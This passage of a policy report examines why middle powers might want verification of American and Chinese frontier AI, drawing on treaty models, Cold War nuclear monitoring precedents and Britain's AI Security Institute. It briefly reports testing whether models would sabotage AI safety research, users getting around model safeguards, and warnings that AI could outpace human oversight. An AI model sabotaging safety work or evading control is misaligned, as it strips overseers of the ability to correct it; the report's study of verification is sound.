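# Middle powers' beliefs about AI and their interest in verifying American and Chinese AI programs

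## Why a state that cannot win the AI race might want verification

The United States and China lead the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. Researchers have drafted international agreements under which these two superpowers would limit or pause that work. Such an agreement needs verification, meaning a way for each side to gather evidence that the other is complying. Other states will live with whatever the superpowers build, but they have little say over the two programs and can see little of them. It is not obvious whether their governments want American and Chinese AI checked, or why they would. They might mainly want to stop either superpower from dominating them, or they might instead fear accidents, hope to receive chips and models in exchange, or hope to gain influence by running the inspections.

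### Middle powers and the gap in computing power

The London think tank Chatham House defines middle powers as countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but still aim to influence its development, use and governance. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) also requires significant institutions and industry, which the least developed countries lack. In *The Awareness Gap*, the policy writer Leicht uses the G20 without the United States and China as a rough list. That list omits Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which both matter here, so it is better to define a middle power more loosely, as a state, or the EU acting as one, with real economic or diplomatic weight but no realistic prospect of leading in frontier AI.

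The gap is easiest to see in compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the United States held 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers in 2025, China held 15%, and the rest of the world held 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and everyone else 13. The computing figures cover only known machines, so they would omit any facility that a government had hidden, which is the kind a treaty partner would most want to find.

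Middle powers are also behind on investment. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) projects that five American companies will make more than $700 billion in capital investments in 2026, much of it for AI. The EU's program for very large AI data centres aims for about €30 billion in investment, most of it private money that has yet to arrive.

The Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that the gap need not be permanent, because a group of "bridge powers" could pool their resources and produce frontier models within a few years. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the two leaders. But it also concedes that keeping up as the frontier advances would probably take much more investment. A tenth of the known computing power, split among many governments, is not much to start with. Middle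 powers have more bargaining power in the supply chain, even those with no chance of winning the race. A single European company, ASML, dominates the market for the machines that print the most advanced chips.

These states mainly lack the ability to examine the AI systems. The United Nations panel found that most governments depend on AI that they cannot "build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local context".

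### Checking a state and testing a company

Governments often discuss treaty verification, which checks states, together with developer evaluation, which checks companies. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) defines verification as any process by which the members of an agreement can assess each other's compliance. In developer evaluation, outsiders test a firm's models or examine its safety practices. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does this kind of evaluation. In May 2026 it announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, in addition to earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

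Even if every one of those models passed, a foreign government would not know whether the American state, or a company working for it, was training something larger at an undeclared site. The tests also provide thin evidence about the models themselves, since government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, according to the United Nations panel. Conversely, inspectors could count every chip in a country and learn very little about whether a particular model is dangerous. A treaty could require model tests, which would then provide part of the evidence of compliance. Without such a treaty, a government's call for independent testing of AI models is not in itself a request for a check on either superpower.

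Inspectors verifying a treaty can examine chips, data centres, training runs and staff, but some of these are much easier for an outsider to observe than others. Satellites and intelligence services can reveal the broad shape of a country's data centres and power supply without its consent. Chips are physical objects, so inspectors can count and track them if the host cooperates. Training runs are much harder to check, because a building full of chips looks the same from outside whatever the chips are calculating. Checking a run requires the host's help, for instance through hardware that records a cryptographic fingerprint of the work without disclosing its content. Interviews with staff are quick to arrange but too unreliable to be the only check on an agreement. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules about data-centre computations today, but could after about five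 years of serious effort.

### Why belief in a decisive lead raises the stakes

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all other states. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument that AI might create one through a feedback loop. Once AI systems do most of the work of AI research, progress no longer depends on the speed of human researchers, so whoever gets there first pulls away, and a lead of months can grow into one that nobody can close. The leader then uses its better AI to improve its weapons, cyberattacks and missile defence until it can disarm its opponents with little loss to itself. It could also make its lead permanent by forcing every other AI program to stop.

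Each step is open to doubt. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) says it is not at all clear that a decisive advantage is possible, because its holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a tolerable level, which is technically very demanding against a nuclear-armed state. The political scientist James Fearon has argued that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Others expect espionage to erode any lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports both objections and still treats the possibility as serious. It says a decisive advantage could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy", from a world in which no authority stands above states to one in which a single state does.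 Most middle powers have no nuclear deterrent, so they can take less comfort than Russia or China from the objection about nuclear retaliation.

Belief in a decisive lead changes what a treaty violation means. If a state hides some extra tanks, its neighbours can usually find them later and respond. If a secret AI program can produce a lead that nobody can reverse, a late discovery is worth almost nothing. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts this into a formula. Two countries agree to pause frontier development, and each could secretly resume. Monitoring turns up a violation at an average rate of *m* findings a month, and the other country has *w* months in which a response would still do some good. Cheating does not pay as long as

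m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln[(T − R) / (C − R)].

Here *T* is the payoff from cheating successfully, *C* the payoff when both keep the pause, and *R* the payoff from an open race. In Gan's illustrative example these are 3.2, 2.5 and 1.0, which makes ξ about 0.38. With a response time of 12 months, inspectors need a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. If each country places twice as much value on controlling the world afterwards and Gan's other inputs stay the same, ξ rises to 0.69 and inspectors need a 50% chance. Cheating also becomes harder to deter as the pause goes on, because compute keeps growing and a secret program that starts later catches up faster. After two years the response time in the example has fallen from 12 months to under six, and the monitoring rate needed to deter cheating has roughly doubled.

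Gan's game has only two players, but we can work out how their bargain would look to a third state. Monitoring just good enough to deter the players would still miss 68% of any breakout attempts. The superpowers may accept that because each can restart its own program when it catches the other, but a middle power has no such program. To keep the chance of a missed breakout to at most 10%, it would need about 0.19 findings a month in this example, which is six times the deterrent level and more than three times what either superpower would be willing to pay for. The numbers are invented, but even if they change, it seems that a state that cannot respond to a violation has reason to want closer inspection than the two states that can.

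### Four motives and what each predicts

Governments do not always state their reasons, and their stated reasons may not be their real ones. One way to test for a motive is to ask what a government with that motive would demand, accept or refuse, and then compare that with what the government did. The test below was devised for this report and is not an established method.

A government that wants verification in order to limit the power the superpowers gain from AI should demand limits on both of them, because restraining only one hands the lead to the other. It should also want inspectors or data of its own, because it has reason to doubt what a superpower says about itself or its treaty partner. Some proposals might calm the superpowers but would not satisfy such a government, because they give a third state nothing it could check for itself. In the draft treaty in *An International Agreement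 to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the United States and China are the first members of the governing council, and the agreement supports their independent efforts to verify compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a scenario in which the United States owns about 80% of the world's AI chips, China threatens war, and the resulting deal places nearly all the monitoring on American soil.

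If a government wants verification for safety reasons, the builder's nationality matters much less. The government fears accidents, misuse or loss of human control. The United Nations panel partly supports this fear, finding that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI are lacking. Such a government should accept any competent inspector, including an American or Chinese one, and should also submit its own developers to the checks. The second prediction is the more useful test of motive, because the checks would burden the government's own developers. A government that wants foreign laboratories inspected but its own exempted is probably worried about something other than safety.

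A middle power whose motive is access offers itself for inspection instead of inspecting others. The supplier can confirm where its chips have gone or who is using its model, and in return it continues the supply. Such a government may have no interest in what happens inside American or Chinese laboratories. There is some reason to expect this motive to be common. *The Race Worth Winning* puts durable access to imported frontier AI first on its list of questions for middle powers. Tanner and colleagues note that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in the consultations for the UN dialogue that received the scientific panel's report.

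The remaining motive is standing: a state supports checks because it hopes to gain influence as a host, inspector or mediator. Competition over who convenes the talks and where the institution is based would be a sign of this motive. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes South Korea, Singapore and India as brokers of this kind, which hedge between the rival camps, align with each selectively, and promote norms that both might accept. A broker needs there to be an agreement and needs a role in it, but may care less about how strict it is.

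A single act will often fit two of these predictions. A state might bid to host an inspectorate because it seeks prestige, or because it wants its own nationals near the evidence. One can tell these motives apart if the government has had to choose between getting the data and hosting the headquarters. Often no such choice has come up, so the motive remains uncertain.

### A simple model of the choice

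It helps to set the dominance, safety and access motives against each other in one calculation. Let *B* be the benefit that a middle power expects from AI if nobody limits it. Let *p* be the chance that a superpower gains a decisive advantage and *D* the loss to the middle power if that happens. Let *q* be the chance of a catastrophe, such as loss of control over an AI system, and *C* its cost. (This *C* has nothing to do with the payoff in Gan's formula.) Without limits the state expects

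B − pD − qC.

Verified limits slow AI down, so the state keeps only a fraction *f* of the benefit. In return they remove a fraction *d* of both risks, which leaves it with

fB − (1 − d)(pD + qC).

Subtracting one expression from the other shows that the state prefers limits when

d(pD + qC) > (1 − f)B.

The left side is the risk that the limits remove, and the right side is the benefit lost because of them. Suppose B = 10, C = 100, f = 0.7 and d = 0.5, which are illustrative values rather than estimates. The limits then reduce the benefit by 3 units, and the choice depends on what the government believes about *p*, *q* and *D*.

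| What the government believes | p | D | q | Risk removed | Cost of limits | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is unlikely to be decisive or catastrophic | 0.02 | 40 | 0.005 | 0.65 | 3 | Reject |
| AI may be decisive, and the winner is not to be trusted | 0.2 | 40 | 0 | 4 | 3 | Accept |
| Both dangers are real but moderate | 0.05 | 40 | 0.05 | 3.5 | 3 | Accept |
| AI may be decisive, but the likely winner is a friend | 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 3 | Reject |

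In the second row, the government accepts limits only because it fears dominance. In the third row, 2.5 of the 3.5 units of benefit come from avoiding catastrophe and 1 from avoiding dominance. Safety is therefore the larger reason, but 2.5 units alone would not outweigh what the government gives up by accepting limits. A government in that position could truthfully give either reason in public, and an observer would be wrong to insist on a single true motive.

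The governments in the second and fourth rows hold the same view of the technology and differ only in how badly they expect the winner to treat them, so the difference in their results comes from distrust. But distrust is not enough by itself. A government that fears the winner (D = 40) but puts the chance of a decisive lead at 2% gains only 0.4 from limits if it sees no risk of catastrophe. Without that risk, *pD* has to exceed 6 before the gain from limits outweighs their drawbacks, which requires a probability above 15% when D is 40 and above 60% when D is 10. So for ordinary values, the dominance motive requires both a belief that AI could be decisive and distrust of whoever gets there first. The exception is a government nearly certain of a decisive outcome, which would want limits even on a friend.

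Patell and Guest distinguish three things a rival of the United States might doubt: whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the Americans are on track to get one, and whether they would use it to destroy other states' independence. The first two doubts lower *p* and the third lowers *D*. For an American ally, the third is presumably strong. But Patell and Guest also point out that a state's intentions can change with its leaders or under the temptation of overwhelming power, so trust in the present American government is an uncertain guide to *D* over a decade. Allies already show some distrust. Chatham House finds that mistrust of American data law shapes how middle powers buy cloud and AI services. But worry about who can read one's files is much less serious than fear of subjugation, and would justify only a modest increase in *D*.

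Leicht argues that most middle powers underestimate the speed and scope of AI progress, and cites as evidence their muted response to an American plan, since withdrawn, to ration advanced chips by country. If Leicht is right, many governments belong in the first row of the table and would turn down verified limits even without any particular confidence in Washington or Beijing.

Poor detection lowers *d*, because a limit that a superpower can evade removes little of the risk. The government in the second row accepts the limits only if *d* is above 0.375. At 0.3 it gains 2.4 and rejects them. Data-centre rules are not yet verifiable, so a government could greatly fear domination and still see no treaty worth signing this year. Funding research into better inspection would be a more sensible response.

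The inequality accounts for access through *f*. If the superpowers promised to share enough of the benefits to raise *f* to 0.95, the state would lose 0.5 units under limits, and even the sceptical government in the first row would agree to them. That government would also agree if it expected very little from AI. With B = 2 and *f* back at 0.7, it would lose 0.6 units and gain 0.65. This complicates the test of motives, because a state that fears being left behind economically may call for limits on both superpowers, just as a state that fears domination would. The inequality does not include standing. It would need a separate term for the reward a state gets from hosting or mediating, and a large enough reward could lead the government in any row to agree to limits.

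The model is crude in other ways. It treats limits as reducing both risks by the same fraction, when a rule could easily do more about accidents than about the balance of power. It also gives the government only two options, but in practice the government could also build its own capacity. That might reduce *D* by making the state harder to coerce, without giving up any of *B*. Most advice to middle powers is of this kind. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends that they specialise in part of the supply chain, align with one superpower, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several sources. Brookings proposes shared infrastructure and joint public purchasing. Both respond to the fear of dependence on the superpowers, but neither proposes verification as the remedy.

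## The nuclear precedent: non-nuclear states that offered to check the superpowers

During the Cold War, some states that could not match the American and Soviet arsenals proposed verification and offered to do part of the work themselves. From 1976, Sweden promoted a worldwide network of seismic stations to detect nuclear tests. France proposed a United Nations satellite agency in 1978, and in the mid-1980s six governments offered to monitor a halt to American and Soviet testing. France is an imperfect example because it had nuclear weapons, but it had no reconnaissance satellites and relied on others for any view of the superpowers' missile sites.

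### France's satellite agency

By the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union used satellites to check each other's compliance with their arms treaties. Almost no other state could do this. In a May 1978 memorandum, France proposed sharing the technique through an International Satellite Monitoring Agency open to every UN member. President Giscard d'Estaing had told the General Assembly a few days earlier that disarmament must proceed "under the control of all", as Dupuy records in *The Structures and the Role of an International Agency*.

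The agency would have monitored disarmament treaties and investigated crises. It would have begun by interpreting pictures supplied by the states that had satellites, then built ground stations to receive the data directly, and finally launched its own satellites. France proposed modest powers for the agency. It could help monitor an existing treaty only if all the parties agreed, and it could investigate an alleged violation only if the accused state consented. The Security Council could also call for an investigation, but either superpower could veto a formal inquiry into its own conduct.

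The United Nations' *Monitoring of disarmament agreements and strengthening of international security* (1979) contains the preliminary findings of a group of government experts, none of them American or Soviet, who studied the plan. Satellite pictures with a resolution of three to five metres would reveal large weapon systems and facilities, but identifying most types of armament would require a resolution of about half a metre, which only a few national systems could provide. Satellites could not verify some treaties, such as the ban on placing nuclear weapons on the seabed, and verifying others would also require inspectors. The experts still judged a gradual approach technically feasible.

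The full study followed in 1981, and *Peacekeeping Satellites* (Dorn 1987) summarises its cost estimates in 1980 prices. The interpretation centre would cost about $8 million to set up and $25–30 million a year to run. Ten receiving stations would add $60–80 million, and three satellites about $1 billion. Even the complete agency would cost well under 1% of the world's annual spending on arms.

By then the United States had already told the United Nations that the agency would be neither feasible nor desirable in the near future. The Secretary-General published its reply with those of other governments in *Vérification des accords de désarmement et renforcement de la sécurité internationale* (1979). The American government expected the members to quarrel over where to point the satellites and what the pictures showed. It argued that a consensus rule would paralyse them, and that few states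 would let a vote settle a question vital to their security. It added that interpreting a picture often depends on secret information from other sources, which the agency would lack, and that the cost might equal the entire United Nations budget. It also doubted that any state would hand over raw pictures, because releasing them could weaken the satellite systems and make cheating easier.

Some of the objections were hard to answer. Spain supported the idea but thought the agency could be fully independent only once it had its own satellites and could launch them. The affordable version would have depended on pictures from the states it was meant to watch, and the independent version would have cost about a billion dollars. But Stansfield Turner, who directed the CIA when France made its proposal, gave a simpler reason for the American refusal. Dorn reports that Turner wrote in 1985 that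 the United States had wanted "exclusive control" over its data, and that he had come to think this was a mistake.

The Soviet Union and the United States both abstained in 1978, when the General Assembly voted 121 to 0 to commission the first study. In 1982 the Soviet Union voted against a resolution to take the plan further, arguing that the agency would monitor states without any link to actual disarmament. The resolution passed by 126 votes to 9, but only a treaty could create the agency, and no government sponsored one.

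### Sweden's seismic experts

An underground nuclear explosion sends waves through the Earth that instruments can pick up thousands of kilometres away, so a state could look for American and Soviet tests from its own territory. Telling a small explosion from an earthquake is harder, as is detecting an explosion muffled by a large cavity. Both require seismologists to combine records from many places. Console, in *The GSE Story*, traces the idea of a global network to a 1969 SIPRI (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute) study that envisaged 50 to 100 high-quality stations.

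In March 1976 Sweden submitted a working paper on monitoring a comprehensive test ban to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament in Geneva. In July the conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts to consider cooperative measures "to detect and identify seismic events". This wording mentioned neither the superpowers nor nuclear tests, and American and Soviet experts both took part. Sweden was open about the group's purpose, and its ambassador told the conference that the group's 1978 report was a most valuable contribution to a monitoring system for a test ban.

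The group then held a trial in 1984, in which national centres exchanged simple measurements, such as the arrival times of waves. In a second trial in 1991, they exchanged full recordings too. *GSETT 3* (1994) describes the plan for a third trial, which began the next year and was meant to be as close as possible to real operation. Ola Dahlman of Sweden chaired both the group's 21st session and its 32nd, according to progress reports to the Conference on Disarmament (1986, 1991).

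When governments finally negotiated a test ban in the mid-1990s, they had a nearly working monitoring system to adopt. During the talks, *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996), from the Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR, drew lessons for the treaty's monitoring network from the third trial. The finished network also detects sound waves in the air and sea and samples the air for radioactive traces. According to NORSAR's *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, 187 states have signed the treaty, but it is not in force because some states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. More than 300 stations operate anyway, and member states can examine the data themselves.

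### The offer of the six nations

Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania began making joint appeals to the superpowers in 1984. The next year, Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. UNIDIR (2026), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, uses this moratorium as a case study of unilateral initiatives. Such initiatives typically have no cooperative monitoring, but the six countries offered to provide it for this one.

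At a summit in Ixtapa, Mexico, in August 1986, the non-nuclear states proposed putting monitoring stations at the American and Soviet test sites and their own observers at other stations in both countries. They also offered to help inspect large chemical explosions, which can look like small nuclear tests. Their public statement, the *Declaración de México* (1986), opens with humanity's right to peace and the memory of Hiroshima.

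Ronald Reagan had answered the six leaders' earlier letters in March. In a statement kept by the Reagan Library (1986), he acknowledged them and urged Moscow to join bilateral talks on better verification of two existing treaties, which limited the size of explosions but did not ban them. He did not offer the six any part in this. Verification was also not the main obstacle to a total ban. By the late 1960s, seismologists could already monitor tests as well as Washington had wanted in 1963. Time reported that Reagan was not eager for a total ban even if the two sides could work out verification, because the military wanted to keep testing new weapons.

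Gorbachev was much more welcoming. In July 1986 he said that he would accept any form of control, national or international, including on-site inspection. On 18 August he extended the moratorium for a third time, in a statement reprinted by Atomwaffen A-Z, a German reference site on nuclear weapons. Accepting inspection was an easy promise to make while the United States refused to stop testing, so it is weak evidence of what Soviet officials would have let the six nations' observers see. Still, the Soviet government let a private group of American scientists install seismic detectors near its test site, which Dorn calls unprecedented.

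The six met again in Stockholm in January 1988 and this time proposed that the United Nations monitor a test ban, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Disarmament call*. The superpowers continued with bilateral talks and in 1990 signed new verification rules for the two older treaties.

### A treaty that inspects everyone else

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires inspection only of its non-nuclear members. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and they promise to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency verify this. The agency's staff study the designs of nuclear plants, check the records of nuclear material and visit the sites.

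India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and has called it discriminatory ever since. It argues that the treaty gives a permanent legal privilege to the states that happened to get nuclear weapons first, and that it enforces the weaker states' promises while trusting the stronger states to keep theirs. India tested its own device in 1974. It objected more to unequal rules than to inspection, so it could reject the treaty and still offer to help inspect the superpowers.

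There is a good case that the bargain served non-nuclear states anyway. Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* treats proliferation as many local rivalries, in each of which two neighbours would both be safer without the bomb but neither wants to be the only one without it. Such a state may care more about inspections of its neighbour than of a distant superpower. The treaty also recognises its members' right to peaceful nuclear technology, which gave many of them a second reason to join.

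The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman see the nonproliferation regime as part bargain and part cartel. In their account, both superpowers learned from early cases, above all France and China, that an ally with its own bomb becomes harder to manage. Each therefore gained from stopping the spread of weapons, even to its own side, and they colluded to coerce holdouts. Because coercion takes considerable resources, the scheme could work only if most states complied willingly, which the treaty's benefits encouraged them to do. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, in a review published by ISSF, thinks they neglect Soviet fear of a nuclear West Germany and the arrival of rough parity between the superpowers, but he does not dispute that the two worked together. The precedent is awkward for middle powers because it shows that two bitter rivals can still agree to limit everyone else.

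In separate work, Coe and Vaynman ask why arms control is so rare. A state will sign only if it can tell whether its rival is complying, and the rival will sign only if the monitoring does not expose it to attack. Let *t* be the degree of transparency, *a* the least that reveals cheating and *b* the most that the inspected state can safely allow. An agreement is possible when

a ≤ t ≤ b,

so if *a* is greater than *b*, no inspection scheme will satisfy both sides. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, whose government had reason to fear that inspectors' findings would guide American bombs. Nikita Khrushchev had raised the same objection in 1955, when Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the superpowers photograph each other's territory from the air. He said that the real purpose was to find Soviet weak points and rocket forces. The argument may also help to explain why so many non-nuclear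 states accepted inspection. A country with no nuclear weapons has none for an inspector to expose, so its *b* is higher.

### What the governments wanted, and what lasted

A government that fears domination should want limits on both superpowers and evidence of its own. Supporters of the satellite agency took nearly this position. Austria wrote in 1979 that almost no state could observe the nuclear weapons that endangered all of them, and that this was a main cause of distrust towards the states that could. Inga Thorsson, Sweden's undersecretary of state for disarmament, said in 1982 that smaller nations could not allow the superpowers a monopoly on observation satellites. But Austria also argued for the agency on safety grounds. A superpower might misread its own data in a crisis and start a war by mistake, and an independent agency could give it a second opinion.

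The evidence about the six nations' motives is more mixed. They asked both superpowers to stop testing and offered their own observers, which fits the dominance motive, but they spoke mainly of human survival. India and Argentina were outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1986 and did not accept full inspection of their own nuclear industries. A government that wanted inspection purely for safety would have accepted it at home. The six leaders were probably also motivated partly by standing, since the initiative gave them a hearing in Washington and Moscow. But by 1988 they were willing to let the United Nations do the monitoring, so they seem to have cared about more than being the inspectors themselves.

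Access explains a good deal about the Non-Proliferation Treaty but little about these three proposals. States may also have supported the treaty because they wanted a neighbour inspected, a motive unrelated to the superpowers.

The seismic group lasted for twenty years partly because it required little of Washington and Moscow. Neither had to accept a limit, admit a foreign inspector or hand over secret images before work began. Most of the instruments already existed and were useful for studying earthquakes, so governments had reason to pay for them even without a treaty. The French agency, by contrast, needed a treaty before it could open, and the six countries needed permission from two governments that preferred to deal with each other. The seismic group's persistence still did not produce the test ban, because negotiations had to wait for the end of the Cold War, almost two decades after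 the experts began work.

AI training lacks the physical signal that let non-nuclear states detect nuclear tests from abroad. Instruments in Sweden can register an explosion in Nevada, but a training run there may leave no trace abroad that distinguishes it from ordinary computing. A middle power could develop and test inspection methods in its own data centres, as Sweden did with its seismic stations. But it would need the host's consent to use them on an American or Chinese training run, and the six nations' offer failed for lack of such consent.

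Consent may be even harder to get for AI. A foreign government can learn from a seismic record that a bomb went off and roughly how large it was, but not how to build one. Close inspection of a training run could reveal methods worth copying, so the host has commercial as well as military secrets to protect. A missed violation could also matter more, because a secret AI program might leave the other superpower unable to respond. A secret nuclear test in 1986 would have broken a promise but would not have had that effect.

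## Britain: AI as a security problem, and independent checks on developers

The six nations never got their observers to an American or Soviet test site. Britain has done better with AI. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, regularly tests American frontier models before their release. The companies consent to this testing, but in September 2026 a request from the White House was enough to interrupt it.

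### From Bletchley to a security institute

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States and China both signed its declaration, which warned that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, either deliberate or accidental. A smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading developers that governments should help test new models before release. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute that month to do its share of this testing.

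In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to leave aside questions such as bias and free speech. The institute's research agenda lists cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks and criminal misuse among its main concerns. The institute has continued to work on loss of control, and in April 2026 it published an update on how it tests whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

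Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, linked the two concerns in an October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He called the safety of the British public a "non-negotiable priority" and said that humans must stay in charge of machines. He compared the present to 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate of four people because nobody was enforcing the laws on child labour. Those inspectors could enter a mill without its owner's consent, but the institute has no such right over an AI laboratory.

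### What the institute can examine

The institute has more than a hundred technical experts, by Narayan's count. A developer gives them a model before release, and they measure what it can do and how easily a user can get around its safeguards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit this work with finding dozens of vulnerabilities and note that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

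In April 2026 the institute evaluated the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. Foreign governments then took an interest in the institute's work, since few of them could have tested such a model themselves. Soon afterwards the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which became the second model, after Mythos, to complete one of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks. A government can learn from such results what attacks to prepare for, but almost nothing about how the company trained the model, what else it is training, or what the American government is doing with AI.

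Companies give the institute access to their models voluntarily. *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that companies do not have to give the institute a new model, tell it about an accident, or act when its assessment of a model is worse than their own. The committee also found a gap in the controls on training and on companies' internal use of models before release. Britain has no power to halt a deployment. The institute is not a regulator, and Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* describes its findings as nonbinding.

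A new law would solve only part of this. Most of the leading models come from companies based in the United States and China, which the committee describes as beyond the reach of British jurisdiction. Parliament might be able to make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but that would not cover models that companies keep for their own use. Chinese developers pose a different problem because they increasingly publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The institute can download and test these models without permission, but only once they are available to everyone else.

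OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models for testing but objected that British methods differ from those of the institute's American counterpart, according to Raconteur, and some critics conclude that no such test can certify a model as safe or unsafe. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, told Burnham in November that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. If a developer can decide what evaluators publish, a foreign government reading the published version learns less than the evaluators did.

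### The interruption of September 2026

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The official explanation was that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models. A senior official gave another reason: "Because they're American companies". By then Anthropic had withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. In June the American government had temporarily cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models.

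The Trump administration reversed its decision in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the first press report of the request and the first report of its withdrawal. The actual interruption was probably longer, because Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had twice declined to submit a model within a month.

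The request was not an order, but the companies still held back. So Britain needs the consent of both the developer and the American government to get access, and it has no legal claim to either. This is much closer to the position of the six nations in 1986 than the institute's reputation suggests. A treaty inspector in the same position could lose access just when a superpower had something to hide.

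### The letter of 29 November

In their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (29 November 2026), the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, reported that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this speeds up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this process will go, and in particular whether AI could build more capable AI with no human involvement (recursive self-improvement). They believed, while again stressing their uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

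The directors hedged much less about current safety methods than about the forecast. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes them as writing that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. They also saw no reliable evidence that current techniques would work on more capable systems.

Some of their evidence came from the developers. OpenAI, for instance, valued its research agents' work in September at roughly twice what it paid its human researchers, not counting pay in shares. This suggests that OpenAI used AI heavily in research, though it does not directly measure how much faster the research went. The institute could not have demanded this figure.

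Burnham was more definite the next day, when he told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, that recursive self-improvement appeared to have come a lot closer in recent months. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript of the exchange. Burnham moved quickly between this danger and ordinary hacking. He said that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and he referred to a recent attack on the work and pensions ministry. Both are security problems for Britain, but they call for different checks. Testing a model before release can show that it is a capable hacker, but is much less useful for finding out whether a laboratory has let AI take over its research, since that could happen long before there is anything to release.

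### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the official text from the Prime Minister's Office, proposes four guardrails. The table below lists them beside some things a treaty inspector would need that the text does not yet provide. The last column is an inference from the text.

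| Guardrail | What the official text asks for | What an inspector would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Control | AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | An agreed test of whether a model meets this standard |
| Openness | Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly | A definition of an incident and a deadline for reporting it |
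| Independent checks | Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks | A right of entry and an agreed standard of good management |
| Public benefit | AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Rules on who may have which models |

The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 summit in Miami, where the United States hands the presidency to Britain. The standards might supply some of what is missing.

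Burnham's spoken version went further than the official one on independent checks. He called this principle "independent verification" and said that the experts might be "potentially embedded within the AI labs", phrases that don't appear in the official text. An expert working inside a lab could see how much of the research AI was doing, and could notice a dangerous experiment in time to stop it. But Burnham raised embedding experts as a possibility at the start of a conversation, so it should not be treated as settled British policy.

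Even the spoken version describes evaluating developers rather than verifying a treaty. The proposed Compact does not limit computing power or capabilities, and no state promises anything about its own program. Suppose the G20 did agree that no member would allow AI research to run without human direction. An expert embedded at an American company could check that the company complied, but could not tell whether an American defence agency was doing the forbidden research at another site, or what China was doing. To verify the agreement, each superpower would have to declare its large data centres, admit inspectors to them, and accept some way of searching for undeclared ones.

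It also matters who employs the embedded experts. If they reported to London, the American government would be letting foreign officials watch its most valuable technology being developed. Two months before Burnham's statement, it had balked at letting foreign officials test finished models first. Experts employed by the companies or by Washington would be easier to accept, but a third state would then have to trust whatever information the superpower chose to share.

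China may object to the public-benefit guardrail. Burnham told the MPs that developers should concentrate models in the hands of good actors. Publishing a model's weights makes it available to anyone, and Chinese developers often do this. The Chinese government could reasonably see such a rule as restricting its companies more than American ones, whatever Burnham intended.

### The case for a British verification industry

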